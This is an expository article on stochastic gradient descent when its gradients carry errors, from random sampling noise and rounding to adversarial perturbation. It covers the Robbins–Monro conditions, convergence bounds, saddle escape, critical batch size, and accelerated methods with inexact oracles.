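# Stochastic gradient descent with corrupted gradients: random noise and adversarial perturbation

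## Stochastic gradient descent and the errors in its gradients

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training machine-learning models, and with a few refinements it trains almost all neural networks. It improves a model in many small steps. Each step follows a quick estimate of the best direction to move, and that estimate is always somewhat wrong. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the first proof that a procedure of this kind can still reach the right answer if its errors are random and average out to zero. Later work studied errors with other causes, including rounding inside a chip and deliberate sabotage of the training.

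### The update

A model's parameters are adjustable numbers that form a vector w. A loss function scores the model on a single example, and lower scores are better. If the task is to predict a number, the loss might be half the squared difference between the prediction and the correct value. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, describes two ways to combine these scores into an overall loss F(w). The expected risk is the average loss over the whole population the examples come from, which nobody can compute exactly because nobody knows that population exactly. The empirical risk is the average loss over the training examples. Training searches for a w that makes F(w) small.

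The gradient ∇F(w) lists the slope of F with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small enough step the opposite way lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats the step w ← w − η∇F(w), where the learning rate η sets how far to move.

An exact gradient of the empirical risk takes a pass through every training example, which is far too expensive for one small step. SGD instead uses a few randomly chosen examples, a mini-batch, and averages their gradients. The result differs from the true gradient by an error vector e, and the update becomes

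w ← w − η(∇F(w) + e).

Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues (2024), in *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient*, write SGD in essentially this form and let the distribution of the error depend on w. The distribution usually does depend on w, because the gradients of the examples in a mini-batch differ more at some parameter values than at others.

For example, suppose a model consists of a single number w, which is its prediction for both of two training examples with correct values 0 and 2. With the half-squared loss, an example with correct value y has gradient w − y. The average over the two is w − 1, so the optimum w* is 1. If w is currently 3, the true gradient is 2, but a mini-batch of one example gives either 3 or 1, so e is +1 or −1 with equal chance. At a learning rate of 0.1, the exact step moves w to 2.8, and the noisy step moves it to 2.7 or 2.9.

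Now suppose a clerk typed 10 for the second value instead of 2. The two gradients at w = 3 are 3 and −7, and their average is −2, which has the wrong sign. Measured against the correct data, e now averages −4 at every w, and training moves w toward 5 instead of 1. The bias, here −4, is the part of the error that remains after averaging over the randomness, and the variance is the spread around that average.

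### Convex and smooth losses

Proofs about SGD need some assumption on the shape of F, and two are common in the literature. Garrigos and Gower (2023) present both in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*.

A convex loss has the shape of a bowl: a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph. For a loss with a gradient everywhere, this is the same as

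F(v) ≥ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩ for all v and w,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Put the optimum w* in place of v, and it follows that the downhill direction −∇F(w) never points away from w*. A convex loss also has no false bottoms, since any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum.

A smooth loss is one whose slope cannot change abruptly. For some constant L,

‖∇F(v) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ L‖v − w‖ for all v and w,

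where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of w, and L measures how quickly that description goes out of date. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 1/L or less never raises the loss.

For a convex loss, convergence means that the excess loss F(w) − F(w*) becomes small. The convergence rate, the main subject of the classical theory, is how fast this happens. Neural network losses have many valleys, and no general theorem guarantees that SGD finds the lowest one. Researchers therefore prove a weaker result, that training reaches a point where ‖∇F(w)‖ is small. This point may be the bottom of a good or bad valley, or a flat stretch between valleys. A small gradient alone does not determine how the trained model behaves on a given input.

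### Where the errors come from

SGD introduces error into its gradients by sampling examples. If the examples in a mini-batch are drawn independently at random from the right population, their average gradient is unbiased. Its variance is inversely proportional to the size of the mini-batch, as Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026) explain in their review of inexact gradients, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*. A mini-batch of 100 has a hundredth of the variance of a single example, and so about a tenth of the typical error. A larger mini-batch therefore gives a more accurate gradient but takes more computation.

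Rounding can introduce systematic errors into gradients. Chips store numbers to limited precision, and some recent training uses only four bits for many of them, which allows at most sixteen different values. Suppose that one entry of a gradient lies three tenths of the way from zero up to the next value that the chip can store. Rounding to the nearest value turns it into zero at every step where the entry is that small. Stochastic rounding moves the entry up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, so the average is exactly right. However, the individual results vary, and in this example the mean squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.21 (in units of the squared gap between the two stored values).

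That trade can be worth making. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), stochastic rounding of the gradients was essential for a 12-billion-parameter language model to converge. It was harmful in the forward pass, where the model computes its predictions, because it amplified the rounding error. A larger mini-batch can offset some of the extra scatter, according to work surveyed in *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (2026). *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) warns that implementations with only a few random bits can bring the bias back.

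Faulty chips can also produce wrong results without raising an alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the same training on fifteen faulty machines and on healthy ones. The largest error they found in a single step's gradient was about 5% of the true gradient's length. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that such faults may behave like harmless numerical noise but can also cause sudden jumps in the loss and lasting changes in the parameters.

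Wrong labels produce misleading gradients even when the arithmetic is correct. For example, a picture of a cat labelled "dog" pulls the model towards the wrong answer. Random mislabelling and an annotator who always confuses the same two species both produce such gradients, but the annotator's mistakes pull consistently in one direction. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training examples so that correctly computed gradients do damage. The attacker may want to ruin the whole model or to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

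Large training runs split each mini-batch across many machines and average the gradients they send back. Some of these machines may be Byzantine workers, meaning machines that can send any vector in place of the gradient, including one that no training example could have produced.

### Four properties of an error

A proof of convergence depends on whether the gradient error has mean zero, how large it can be, how often it occurs, and what any adversary knows when choosing it. The proof does not use the cause of the error or the motive behind it.

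An error has "mean zero" here only if it averages to zero given everything that happened before the step. Suppose an adversary pushes w to the left for the first half of the run and to the right for the second half. The pushes sum to zero, but they don't count as random noise because anyone who knows the plan can predict each one. Rounding to the nearest value also fails this test, even though no adversary is involved. Berahas and colleagues separate bias from variance using the standard identity that the mean squared error of a gradient estimate equals the squared length of its bias plus its variance. Two estimates can therefore have the same mean squared error even when one has only bias and the other only variance.

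Berahas and colleagues distinguish absolute error from relative error. A relative error is at most some fraction of the true gradient, so it shrinks as training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, and it usually does little harm if the fraction is small enough. An absolute error does not shrink in this way, and it generally limits the accuracy that can be guaranteed. The clerk's typing mistake was an absolute error of −4. It hardly matters at w = 101, where the true gradient is 100, but close to the optimum it is larger than the true gradient. An error's initial size can also be a poor guide to its lasting effect. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of hardware faults in language model training, notes that some large deviations fade as training continues, while other errors bias later updates and do lasting damage.

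The frequency of errors matters most when a single error can be any size. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) considers an adversary who can replace at most k of the T gradients in a run with arbitrary vectors. Other models cap the share of bad examples or bad machines. *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors* (2025) limits size and frequency together, with a corruption budget on the sum of the squared lengths of all errors. A budget of 100 allows one error of length 10 or a hundred errors of length 1, so the adversary has to decide when to use it.

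Of an adversary's properties, knowledge is the one with no counterpart in ordinary noise. An oblivious adversary must choose its corruption before seeing the sample, while an adaptive adversary sees the sample first; *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) gives the standard definitions. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give an example where seeing the sample makes the adversary much more powerful. A statistician draws numbers at random from an unknown subset of the numbers from 1 to a million and wants to estimate its size. Repeats are informative because they tend to appear sooner when the subset is small. If the adversary has to fix a rule for deleting draws in advance, roughly a thousand draws are enough. An adversary who can inspect the draws deletes the repeats, and the statistician then needs roughly a million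 (both figures leave out logarithmic factors).

Despite that gap, the main theorem of Blanc and Valiant limits how much such knowledge helps the adversary. If an algorithm copes with an oblivious adversary using n examples, it will do almost as well against an adaptive adversary when run on a random subsample of n examples from a much larger data set that the adversary has corrupted. In their bound, however, the size of that data set grows as n⁴, which for n = 100 is already 100 million before any other factors. The theorem also assumes that the adversary corrupts the data before the algorithm runs, so it does not extend to an adversary who watches w change during SGD and responds at each step.

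### The range from random to adversarial

"Random" and "adversarial" are the two ends of a range, and much of the literature deals with cases in between.

| Error | Mean zero? | Size | How often | What its author knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch sampling | Yes | Finite variance | Every step | There is no author |
| Oblivious outliers | Not necessarily | No limit | At most a set share of gradients, on average | Nothing about the current w or the sampled examples |
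| Fixed poisoned data set | No | Whatever a permitted example can produce | When a mini-batch includes a bad example | Perhaps the clean data and the training method, but not the course of the run |
| Adaptive adversary during training | No | No limit | At most k of T steps | The past, the current w and the honest gradient |

Diakonikolas, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced the model in the second row in *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise*. On top of ordinary sampling noise, they add an error that is independent of w and exactly zero with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise the error can be anything, and it need not even have a mean. If the outliers are rare enough, their algorithm still finds a single point with a small gradient. If half or more of the gradients may be bad, no algorithm can do that. In their one-parameter example, the loss is w², with gradient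 2w, and the error is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the observed gradients are 2w − 2, 2w and 2w + 2. A loss of (w − 1)² with errors of 0, 2 or 4 gives the same three values, so no amount of data can settle whether the optimum is 0 or 1, even though no adversary is reacting to the algorithm. In such cases, an algorithm can at best return a short list of candidates that includes a good one.

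Someone who poisons a data set can know much more, but has to finish before training begins. After that, the bad examples turn up in mini-batches at random. Even this kind of attack is closely related to random corruption. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) points out that "data poisoning" is the usual name for the adaptive form of a much older model from statistics. In that model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, a fixed share of the sample comes from some other distribution, chosen in advance.

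The adversary in the last row knows everything except the outcomes of future random draws, so it can also wait until a perturbation would do the most damage. At any single step, the error it causes may be no larger than one from an unlucky mini-batch.

SGD tolerates random errors of that length at every step. Does this tolerance give it any protection against errors that an adversary chooses?

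## Why random errors average out: results from 1951 onwards

SGD tolerates large random errors because they mostly cancel over many steps. The proof is short, and adversarial errors would behave differently from random ones in one line of it.

### Two conditions on the learning rate

Robbins and Monro designed the procedure in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951) for use in experiments. Suppose a biologist wants to find the dose at which half of all animals respond. Each trial gives only a yes or a no, and the chance of a yes rises with the dose in an unknown way. The Robbins–Monro procedure lowers the dose after a yes and raises it after a no, by amounts that shrink as the trials go on. SGD does the same with a noisy gradient in place of the response and zero as the target.

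Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared distance to the right answer goes to zero if the learning rates η₁, η₂, … satisfy two conditions (they wrote the first in a different but equivalent form):

Ση_t = ∞ and Ση_t² < ∞.

The first condition lets w travel as far as it needs to. If no gradient is longer than C, w can't move farther than C times the sum of the learning rates, so a finite sum may leave it short of the optimum. In the earlier two-example model, the optimum is 1. If w starts at 3 and the learning rate halves at every step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the rates sum to 1 and w stalls at about 1.58 on average, with 29% of the original distance left.

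The second condition limits the effect of noise. Each error adds an amount proportional to η_t² to the expected squared distance, so if these squares have a finite sum, the late errors together add little. A constant learning rate violates this condition. At a constant rate of 0.1, w in the example keeps fluctuating around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

The choice η_t = 1/t satisfies both conditions. In the example it makes w equal to the plain average of the correct values drawn so far, and the standard deviation of that average after T draws is 1/√T.

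The 1951 theorem gave no rate of convergence. It also assumed that every observation lies within fixed limits, and Robbins and Monro wrote that they did not know whether a finite variance would be enough. In 1954, Chung's *On a Stochastic Approximation Method* showed how to choose the learning rates to establish the size of the remaining error. One of Chung's two cases replaced the fixed limits with a weaker condition on the moments of the noise.

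### The cross term

Robbins and Monro followed the squared distance from the optimum through a single step, and modern proofs for convex losses still do. Put the SGD update into ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² and multiply out:

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − w*⟩ − 2η⟨e_t, w_t − w*⟩ + η²‖∇F(w_t) + e_t‖².

For a convex loss, ⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − w*⟩ is at least the excess loss F(w_t) − F(w*), so the term with the true gradient shortens the distance from w_t to w* whenever the excess loss is positive.

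The cross term −2η⟨e_t, w_t − w*⟩ is potentially the most harmful, because it is proportional to η and not to η², which is far smaller at a low learning rate. It is positive when the error pushes w away from the optimum and negative when the error happens to help. However, SGD computes w_t before it draws the mini-batch that produces e_t. Given everything that happened up to that moment, w_t − w* is a fixed vector, and therefore

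E[⟨e_t, w_t − w*⟩ | past] = ⟨E[e_t | past], w_t − w*⟩ = ⟨0, w_t − w*⟩ = 0.

So the cross term is zero on average. The product of ∇F(w_t) and e_t inside the last term also averages to zero, for the same reason, and the only error term that remains is η²‖e_t‖².

In the example at w = 3, with a learning rate of 0.1, an exact step leaves a squared distance of 1.8² = 3.24. A noisy step leaves either 1.7² = 2.89 or 1.9² = 3.61, which average to 3.25. The error is half the size of the true gradient but raises the expected squared distance by only 0.01.

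To turn this into a rate, suppose that training starts at a distance D from the optimum and that the squared length of the noisy gradient averages at most G². Taking expectations and rearranging gives

2η E[F(w_t) − F(w*)] ≤ E‖w_t − w*‖² − E‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² + η²G².

Now add up these inequalities over T steps. The distances cancel in pairs, apart from the initial D² and a final distance that enters with a minus sign and can only help. Dividing by 2ηT gives

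average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

A higher learning rate reduces the first part, which comes from the starting distance, but increases the second, which includes the noise. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), which gives **DG/√T**. Because the loss is convex, the average of all the w_t has an excess loss no higher than this, and making this bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

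The square root arises because random errors partly cancel when added. Suppose there are 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. If a fair coin decides each sign, the sum is typically about √10,000 = 100 away from zero. If all the errors have the same sign, the sum is 10,000 away from zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring the true gradient, the random errors would move w by about 1 and the same-sign errors would move it by 100.

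The errors do not have to be independent for this to hold. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) uses a lemma for errors that each have mean zero given the earlier ones. The expected squared length of their sum is then at most the sum of their variances. As before, squaring the sum produces products of pairs of errors, and each product averages to zero because the later error has mean zero given the earlier one.

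The lemma also bounds the probability of a large total error in a single run. From the variance alone, the chance that the 10,000 random signs sum to 1,000 or more in either direction is at most 1%. For errors that are very unlikely to be far above their typical size, a second part of the lemma gives a much stronger bound, which for the random signs is below one in 200,000.

### Can any algorithm do better?

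For convex losses in general, no algorithm using the same noisy gradients can improve on the 1/√T rate by more than a constant factor. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved the first results of this kind. Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues sharpened them in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (2010) by treating optimisation as a statistical estimation problem. An algorithm that found a good w faster than the bound allows would also identify an unknown quantity from less data than is needed to identify it.

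Suppose that w must stay between −1 and 1, and that the loss is a straight line with slope δ or −δ. Each noisy gradient is +1 or −1, and its average is the slope. The algorithm has to determine the sign of the slope from T of these gradients. Their sum has mean δT or −δT, depending on the slope, and a standard deviation of about √T, so the algorithm can't reliably determine the sign unless δ is well above 1/√T. If δ is equal to 1/√T, any algorithm will sometimes choose the wrong end, where the loss is 2/√T above its minimum.

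Convergence can be faster when a convex loss curves upward everywhere at no less than some fixed rate, as it does in the two-example model. In that model, the plain average has an expected excess loss of 1/(2T).

### Losses with many valleys

Ghadimi and Lan extended the theory to smooth losses that are not convex, which include those of many neural networks. The direction of the optimum is no longer a useful guide, so they follow the loss itself. Smoothness gives

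F(w_{t+1}) ≤ F(w_t) − η⟨∇F(w_t), ∇F(w_t) + e_t⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖∇F(w_t) + e_t‖².

The error now forms a product with ∇F(w_t) instead of w_t − w*. The past determines ∇F(w_t) too, so this product also averages to zero. Let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and let σ² be the variance of the error. For a learning rate of at most 1/L, adding up the steps gives

average of E‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηLσ².

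With the best learning rate and a long run, the right-hand side is of order σ√(LΔ/T). This bounds the *squared* gradient, so the bound on the gradient itself shrinks like T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many steps.

Ghadimi and Lan choose which w to keep by picking one of the T points at random. This works because the squared gradient is small on average over the run. Averaging the points is unsafe, because the average of points in two valleys may lie on the ridge between them. Picking the point with the smallest gradient would require exact gradients, which SGD does not have.

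No algorithm can improve on SGD's slow rate in the worst case without further assumptions. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that any algorithm needs on the order of LΔσ²/ε⁴ noisy gradients in the worst case to bring the expected length of the gradient down to ε. In the loss they construct, an algorithm must find about LΔ/ε² coordinates one after another, and even an exact gradient reveals at most one new coordinate. They put all the noise on the next coordinate, so that a noisy gradient reveals it only with probability about ε²/σ². If σ is ten times ε, finding each coordinate takes about a hundred noisy gradients. The noise therefore multiplies the number of gradients the search needs, whereas for convex losses it adds to that number. Other algorithms can reduce ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³, but only if they can evaluate the same random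 example at two values of w and the examples' gradients change smoothly enough.

### How noise helps at saddle points

A small gradient can also mean that w is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Consider F(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2. From any starting point with y = 0, exact gradient descent converges to the saddle at the origin. Any displacement in y would let it escape, because every step multiplies y by 1 + η. At a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement of 0.001 grows to 1 in 73 steps. Gradient noise can supply the displacement when y starts at 0. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) works out this mechanism exactly for quadratic losses.

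A random starting point also provides some displacement, but it may not be enough. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of fairly ordinary losses on which exact gradient descent takes exponential time to get past the saddles, even from natural random starting points. Adding small random perturbations reduces this to polynomial time.

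Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, proved a similar result for SGD with a little extra noise. It reaches a point with a small gradient and no strong downward curvature in about ε⁻⁴ steps, which is the number SGD needs to reach a small gradient alone, up to logarithmic factors. This holds if the gradient on each example changes smoothly with w; without that assumption, their bound also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. An earlier analysis by Hadi Daneshmand and colleagues assumed that the sampling noise already has enough variance in the direction of escape.

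That assumption may fail in practice. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a lookup task. Each item had several possible answers, and an extra symbol in the input determined the right one. The network soon learned the possible answers but then stayed near a saddle, often for thousands of steps, before it began to use the symbol. More noise lengthened this delay. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 multiplied the amount of data processed before the escape by 3.6, and cutting the batch from 128 examples to 32 multiplied it by 1.8.

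Sahasrabudhe's explanation is that the noise mostly pushed w along steep directions, while the direction leading out was hundreds of times less curved. The experiments did not measure the noise's direction, so this remains a conjecture. The evidence for the delay is fairly weak. Most settings had a single run, repeated runs in related experiments varied a lot, and a higher learning rate changes the step size as well as the noise.

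The theorems on rapid escape also require the saddle to have clear downward curvature. According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), the point where all the weights of a deep network are zero can be a flatter saddle, which those theorems do not cover.

### When larger batches stop paying

The most direct way to reduce noise is to average more examples. Robbins and Monro already suggested making a group of observations at each dose before changing it. With a batch of m examples the variance is σ²/m, and the bound that Ghadimi and Lan prove for smooth convex losses becomes

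expected excess loss ≤ LD²/T + 2Dσ/√(mT).

The second part depends only on mT, the total number of examples. As long as it dominates, doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps loses little accuracy. Many machines can share the work of a large batch, so the run finishes sooner. But averaging does not reduce the first part, which depends on the number of steps. Once that part dominates, most of the extra examples in a larger batch are wasted.

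The turning point is known as the critical batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) defines it in terms of the number of updates needed to reach a given loss: below the critical size, doubling the batch roughly halves that number, and above it the returns diminish. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed to predict it from the gradient noise scale, which in its simple form is

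variance of a single example's gradient / ‖∇F(w)‖².

When the batch size equals the noise scale, the noise is as large as the true gradient. In the two-example model, the variance is 1, so the noise scale is 1/4 at w = 3, where the true gradient is 2. At w = 1.1, the true gradient is only 0.1 and the noise scale is 100. Large batches are therefore most useful late in training, when the gradient is small relative to the noise.

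The critical batch size grows as a language model trains, but the noise scale predicts it poorly. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training from checkpoints of two open language models, with one and seven billion parameters. From each checkpoint they trained with several batch sizes for two billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. They then trained the smaller model with a batch that started small and doubled twice, and reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps.

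Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, found a smaller discrepancy between the noise scale and the critical batch size in 433 training runs. For language models of up to a billion parameters, both reached about a million tokens. The noise scale still tended to underestimate the critical batch size for language models and image generators, and to overestimate it for image classifiers. Part of the disagreement with Merrill and colleagues comes from how the critical batch size is defined. Aach and colleagues call a batch critical when its overhead passes 20%, while Merrill and colleagues look for the largest batch from which the loss still recovers.

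The theory behind the noise scale also assumes plain SGD and, in its simple form, a loss that curves equally in every direction. Language models usually train with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and their losses curve very unevenly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimator.

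The best batch size seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula for the final loss with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps, similar in form to the convergence bounds. In this formula, the best batch size grows roughly as the 0.57th power of the number of training tokens, so with ten times as much data it is about 3.7 times as large. For 100 billion tokens, it is about 1.1 million tokens. The form of the formula makes the best batch size independent of model size, but earlier experiments support this independence. The batch size need not be exact, since any value within a roughly fourfold range wastes at most 5% of the computation.

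For a fixed number of examples, the bound for plain SGD is lowest with a batch size of one, but the best batch size in these runs, which used a version of Adam, was far larger.

The benefit of larger batches is also limited in reinforcement learning for language models, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), runs with up to 1,024 prompts per batch made about the same progress per sample, but progress per sample differed at 2,048 and 4,096 prompts.

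### What the proofs assume about the error

The proofs require the error to have mean zero given the past, which removes the cross term in expectation. They also require finite variance, which keeps the expected value of the remaining term, η²‖e_t‖², finite. If the variance is infinite, these bounds give no guarantee, and the usual remedy is to clip the gradients.

Standard treatments often also assume that the error is independent of the current position w_t. Ghadimi and Lan point out that the proof does not need this assumption. The spread of the error may depend on w_t, as it usually does with mini-batches, provided that the mean is zero for every w_t.

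Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and every error has size 1 and pushes w away from the optimum w*. If w spends half its time on each side of w*, the errors average to zero over the run and have variance 1. But the cross term is +2η|w_t − w*| at every step, so it never cancels. An adversary can choose such errors knowing only which side of w* the parameter is on.

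## Errors that do not average out: bounds from 2008 onwards

If an adversary sees w_t before choosing e_t and always pushes w straight away from the optimum, the cross term at every step is

−2η⟨e_t, w_t − w*⟩ = 2η‖e_t‖‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ 2ηD‖e_t‖.

Here D bounds the distance between w and w* throughout the run, not only at the start. Some algorithms enforce such a bound by moving w back to the edge of a fixed ball whenever a step takes it outside.

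Ordinary sampling noise may be present too, but its own cross term still averages to zero. Let e_t be the adversary's part of the error, with a length of at most B, and let the honest gradients have a mean squared length of at most G². Adding up the steps as before gives

average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + η(G + B)²/2 + D × (average of ‖e_t‖).

The last term does not contain η. Lowering the learning rate and running longer together remove the effect of random noise, but not the effect of an adversary who maintains the same average error.

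### Random and constant errors of the same size

Take the loss F(w) = w²/2, which has gradient w and optimum 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces w with 0.9w − 0.1e. After many steps, w is therefore a weighted sum of past errors with its sign reversed:

w = −(0.1 × latest error + 0.09 × the one before + 0.081 × the one before that + …).

The weights sum to 1, so if every error is −1, w settles at 1, where the true gradient cancels the error. If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the variance of w is the sum of the *squared* weights, which is η/(2 − η) ≈ 0.053. The typical displacement is only 0.23, as in the two-example model.

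| Learning rate | Typical displacement, random errors | Final displacement, constant error | Steps to cover 99% of that distance | Largest displacement if the sign flips every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1 | 44 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 1 | 459 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1 | 4,603 | 0.05 |

Lowering the learning rate η shrinks the effect of random errors but only delays the effect of a constant one. The last column is an intermediate case. SGD in effect averages the errors of roughly the last 1/η steps, so errors that change sign much more often than once every 1/η steps mostly cancel, even if an adversary chose them. An adversary can do lasting damage only by keeping the errors in the same direction for about 1/η steps or more.

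In this example, watching w gives the adversary no extra power. The weights sum to 1, so errors of length 1 can never hold w farther than 1 from the optimum, and a constant error already holds it at that distance.

### Absolute and relative errors

An absolute error satisfies ‖e‖ ≤ B for some fixed B, and a relative error satisfies ‖e‖ ≤ r‖∇F(w)‖ for some fraction r. A single inequality covers both, and it holds for any smooth loss, convex or not. Put the update into the smoothness inequality from the previous section and use a learning rate of at most 1/L. The inner products of ∇F and e then cancel, which leaves

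F(w_{t+1}) ≤ F(w_t) − (η/2)‖∇F(w_t)‖² + (η/2)‖e_t‖².

With an absolute error, the loss is certain to fall whenever the true gradient is longer than B. Adding up the steps gives

average of ‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + B²,

where Δ is again the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. This makes B an error floor for the gradient. No better analysis could remove it, because once the true gradient is no longer than B, the adversary can send e = −∇F(w) and w stops moving.

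Even when the floor for the gradient is low, w can end up far from the minimum. If the loss is 0.005w², a constant unit error moves w to 100 and leaves an excess loss of 50, whereas for w²/2 the same error leaves an excess loss of 0.5. A small persistent error therefore has the largest effect in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

With a relative error, ‖e_t‖² is at most r²‖∇F(w_t)‖², and the same sum gives

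average of ‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/((1 − r²)ηT).

As long as r is below 1, there is no floor and training still converges exactly, but it takes longer. The bound requires a third more steps at r = 0.5 and about five times as many at r = 0.9. For w²/2 with a learning rate of 0.1, the worst error at r = 0.5 multiplies w by 0.95 at each step instead of 0.9, so w halves about every 14 steps instead of every 7. At r = 1, the adversary can cancel every gradient.

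In practice, gradients often contain both a bias and random noise, and researchers call training with them biased SGD. If the bias is at most B and the noise has variance σ², the same derivation gives

average of E‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηLσ² + B².

Suppose L = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the bias is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the noise adds 10 to the bound and the bias adds 1, so the bias may be hard to notice. At a learning rate of 0.001, the noise adds 0.1 and the bias still adds 1. Likewise, a larger mini-batch reduces the variance but not any bias in the data.

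### Accelerated methods and inexact gradients

Some errors result from saving computation. For example, finding a gradient can involve solving another optimisation problem, and it may be sensible to stop before the solution is exact. Optimisation theorists call any procedure that returns a gradient an oracle, and one that returns an approximate gradient an inexact oracle. No adversary chooses its errors, but nothing ensures that they average out, so the theory allows for the worst case.

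Much of this theory concerns the fast gradient method, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983. With exact gradients, it reduces the excess loss of a smooth convex function like 1/T², compared with 1/T for plain gradient descent. In 2008, d'Aspremont, in *Smooth Optimization with Approximate Gradient*, proved that it keeps this rate with inexact gradients if w stays in a bounded set and the errors satisfy

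|⟨e, y − z⟩| ≤ δ for all y and z in the set.

The method then ends within 3δ of the minimum. The errors do not build up, because the total error after each step is a weighted average of the previous total and 3δ. The aim was to save computation on problems where an exact gradient requires all the eigenvalues of a large matrix. A rough estimate for a random matrix with 5,000 rows suggested that about three eigenvalues would be enough, but the savings in d'Aspremont's experiments varied greatly with the problem.

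Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov (2011), in *First-order methods of smooth convex optimization with inexact oracle*, reached a less favourable result under a weaker condition. At each point y, their oracle returns an approximate value f̃ and an approximate gradient g̃ such that

0 ≤ F(x) − [f̃ + ⟨g̃, x − y⟩] ≤ (L/2)‖x − y‖² + δ for all x.

The bracket is a straight-line estimate of the loss. It must never be above the true loss, and it may fall short by δ more than smoothness already allows. Let D be the starting distance from the optimum. The guarantees after T steps are

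plain gradient descent: LD²/(2T) + δ

fast gradient method: 4LD²/((T + 1)(T + 2)) + (T + 3)δ/3.

Suppose L = D = 1 and δ is one millionth. The bound for the fast method reaches its lowest value, about 0.00014, after 287 steps. Plain gradient descent needs about 3,500 steps for the same guarantee. But after a million steps its bound is 0.0000015, while the bound for the fast method has risen to 0.33. The bound for plain gradient descent weights each error by the weight of its own gradient, so the weighted average stays at δ, whereas the bound for the fast method weights each error by the combined weight of all the gradients up to that step, so the total grows with T.

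The two results are compatible because they measure δ differently. Under the condition of Devolder and colleagues, a δ of one millionth still allows the gradient to be off by up to √(2δL), or about 0.0014 when L = 1. D'Aspremont's condition limits the gradient error directly, so the same δ requires a far more accurate gradient. Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Accelerated Methods With Inexact Oracle Under Absolute Error Bound*, also limit the gradient error directly, and work out how accurate each gradient must be for the accumulated error to stay smaller than the part of the bound that vanishes with more steps.

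Under the condition of Devolder and colleagues, no fast method can avoid accumulation. If a method guarantees an excess loss of order LD²/T^p with exact gradients, and inexact ones add an error of order T^q δ, then q must be at least p − 1. The proof uses losses with sharp corners, where the slope jumps. Such a loss is not smooth for any finite L, but if its slopes differ by at most M, it satisfies the inexact condition for *every* δ > 0, with L = M²/(2δ). Choosing the best δ then gives an excess loss of order MD/T^((p − q)/2). No method can improve on 1/√T for these losses in general, so p − q is at most 1. Plain gradient descent (p = 1, q = 0) and the fast method (p = 2, q = 1) both have the smallest q possible for their p.

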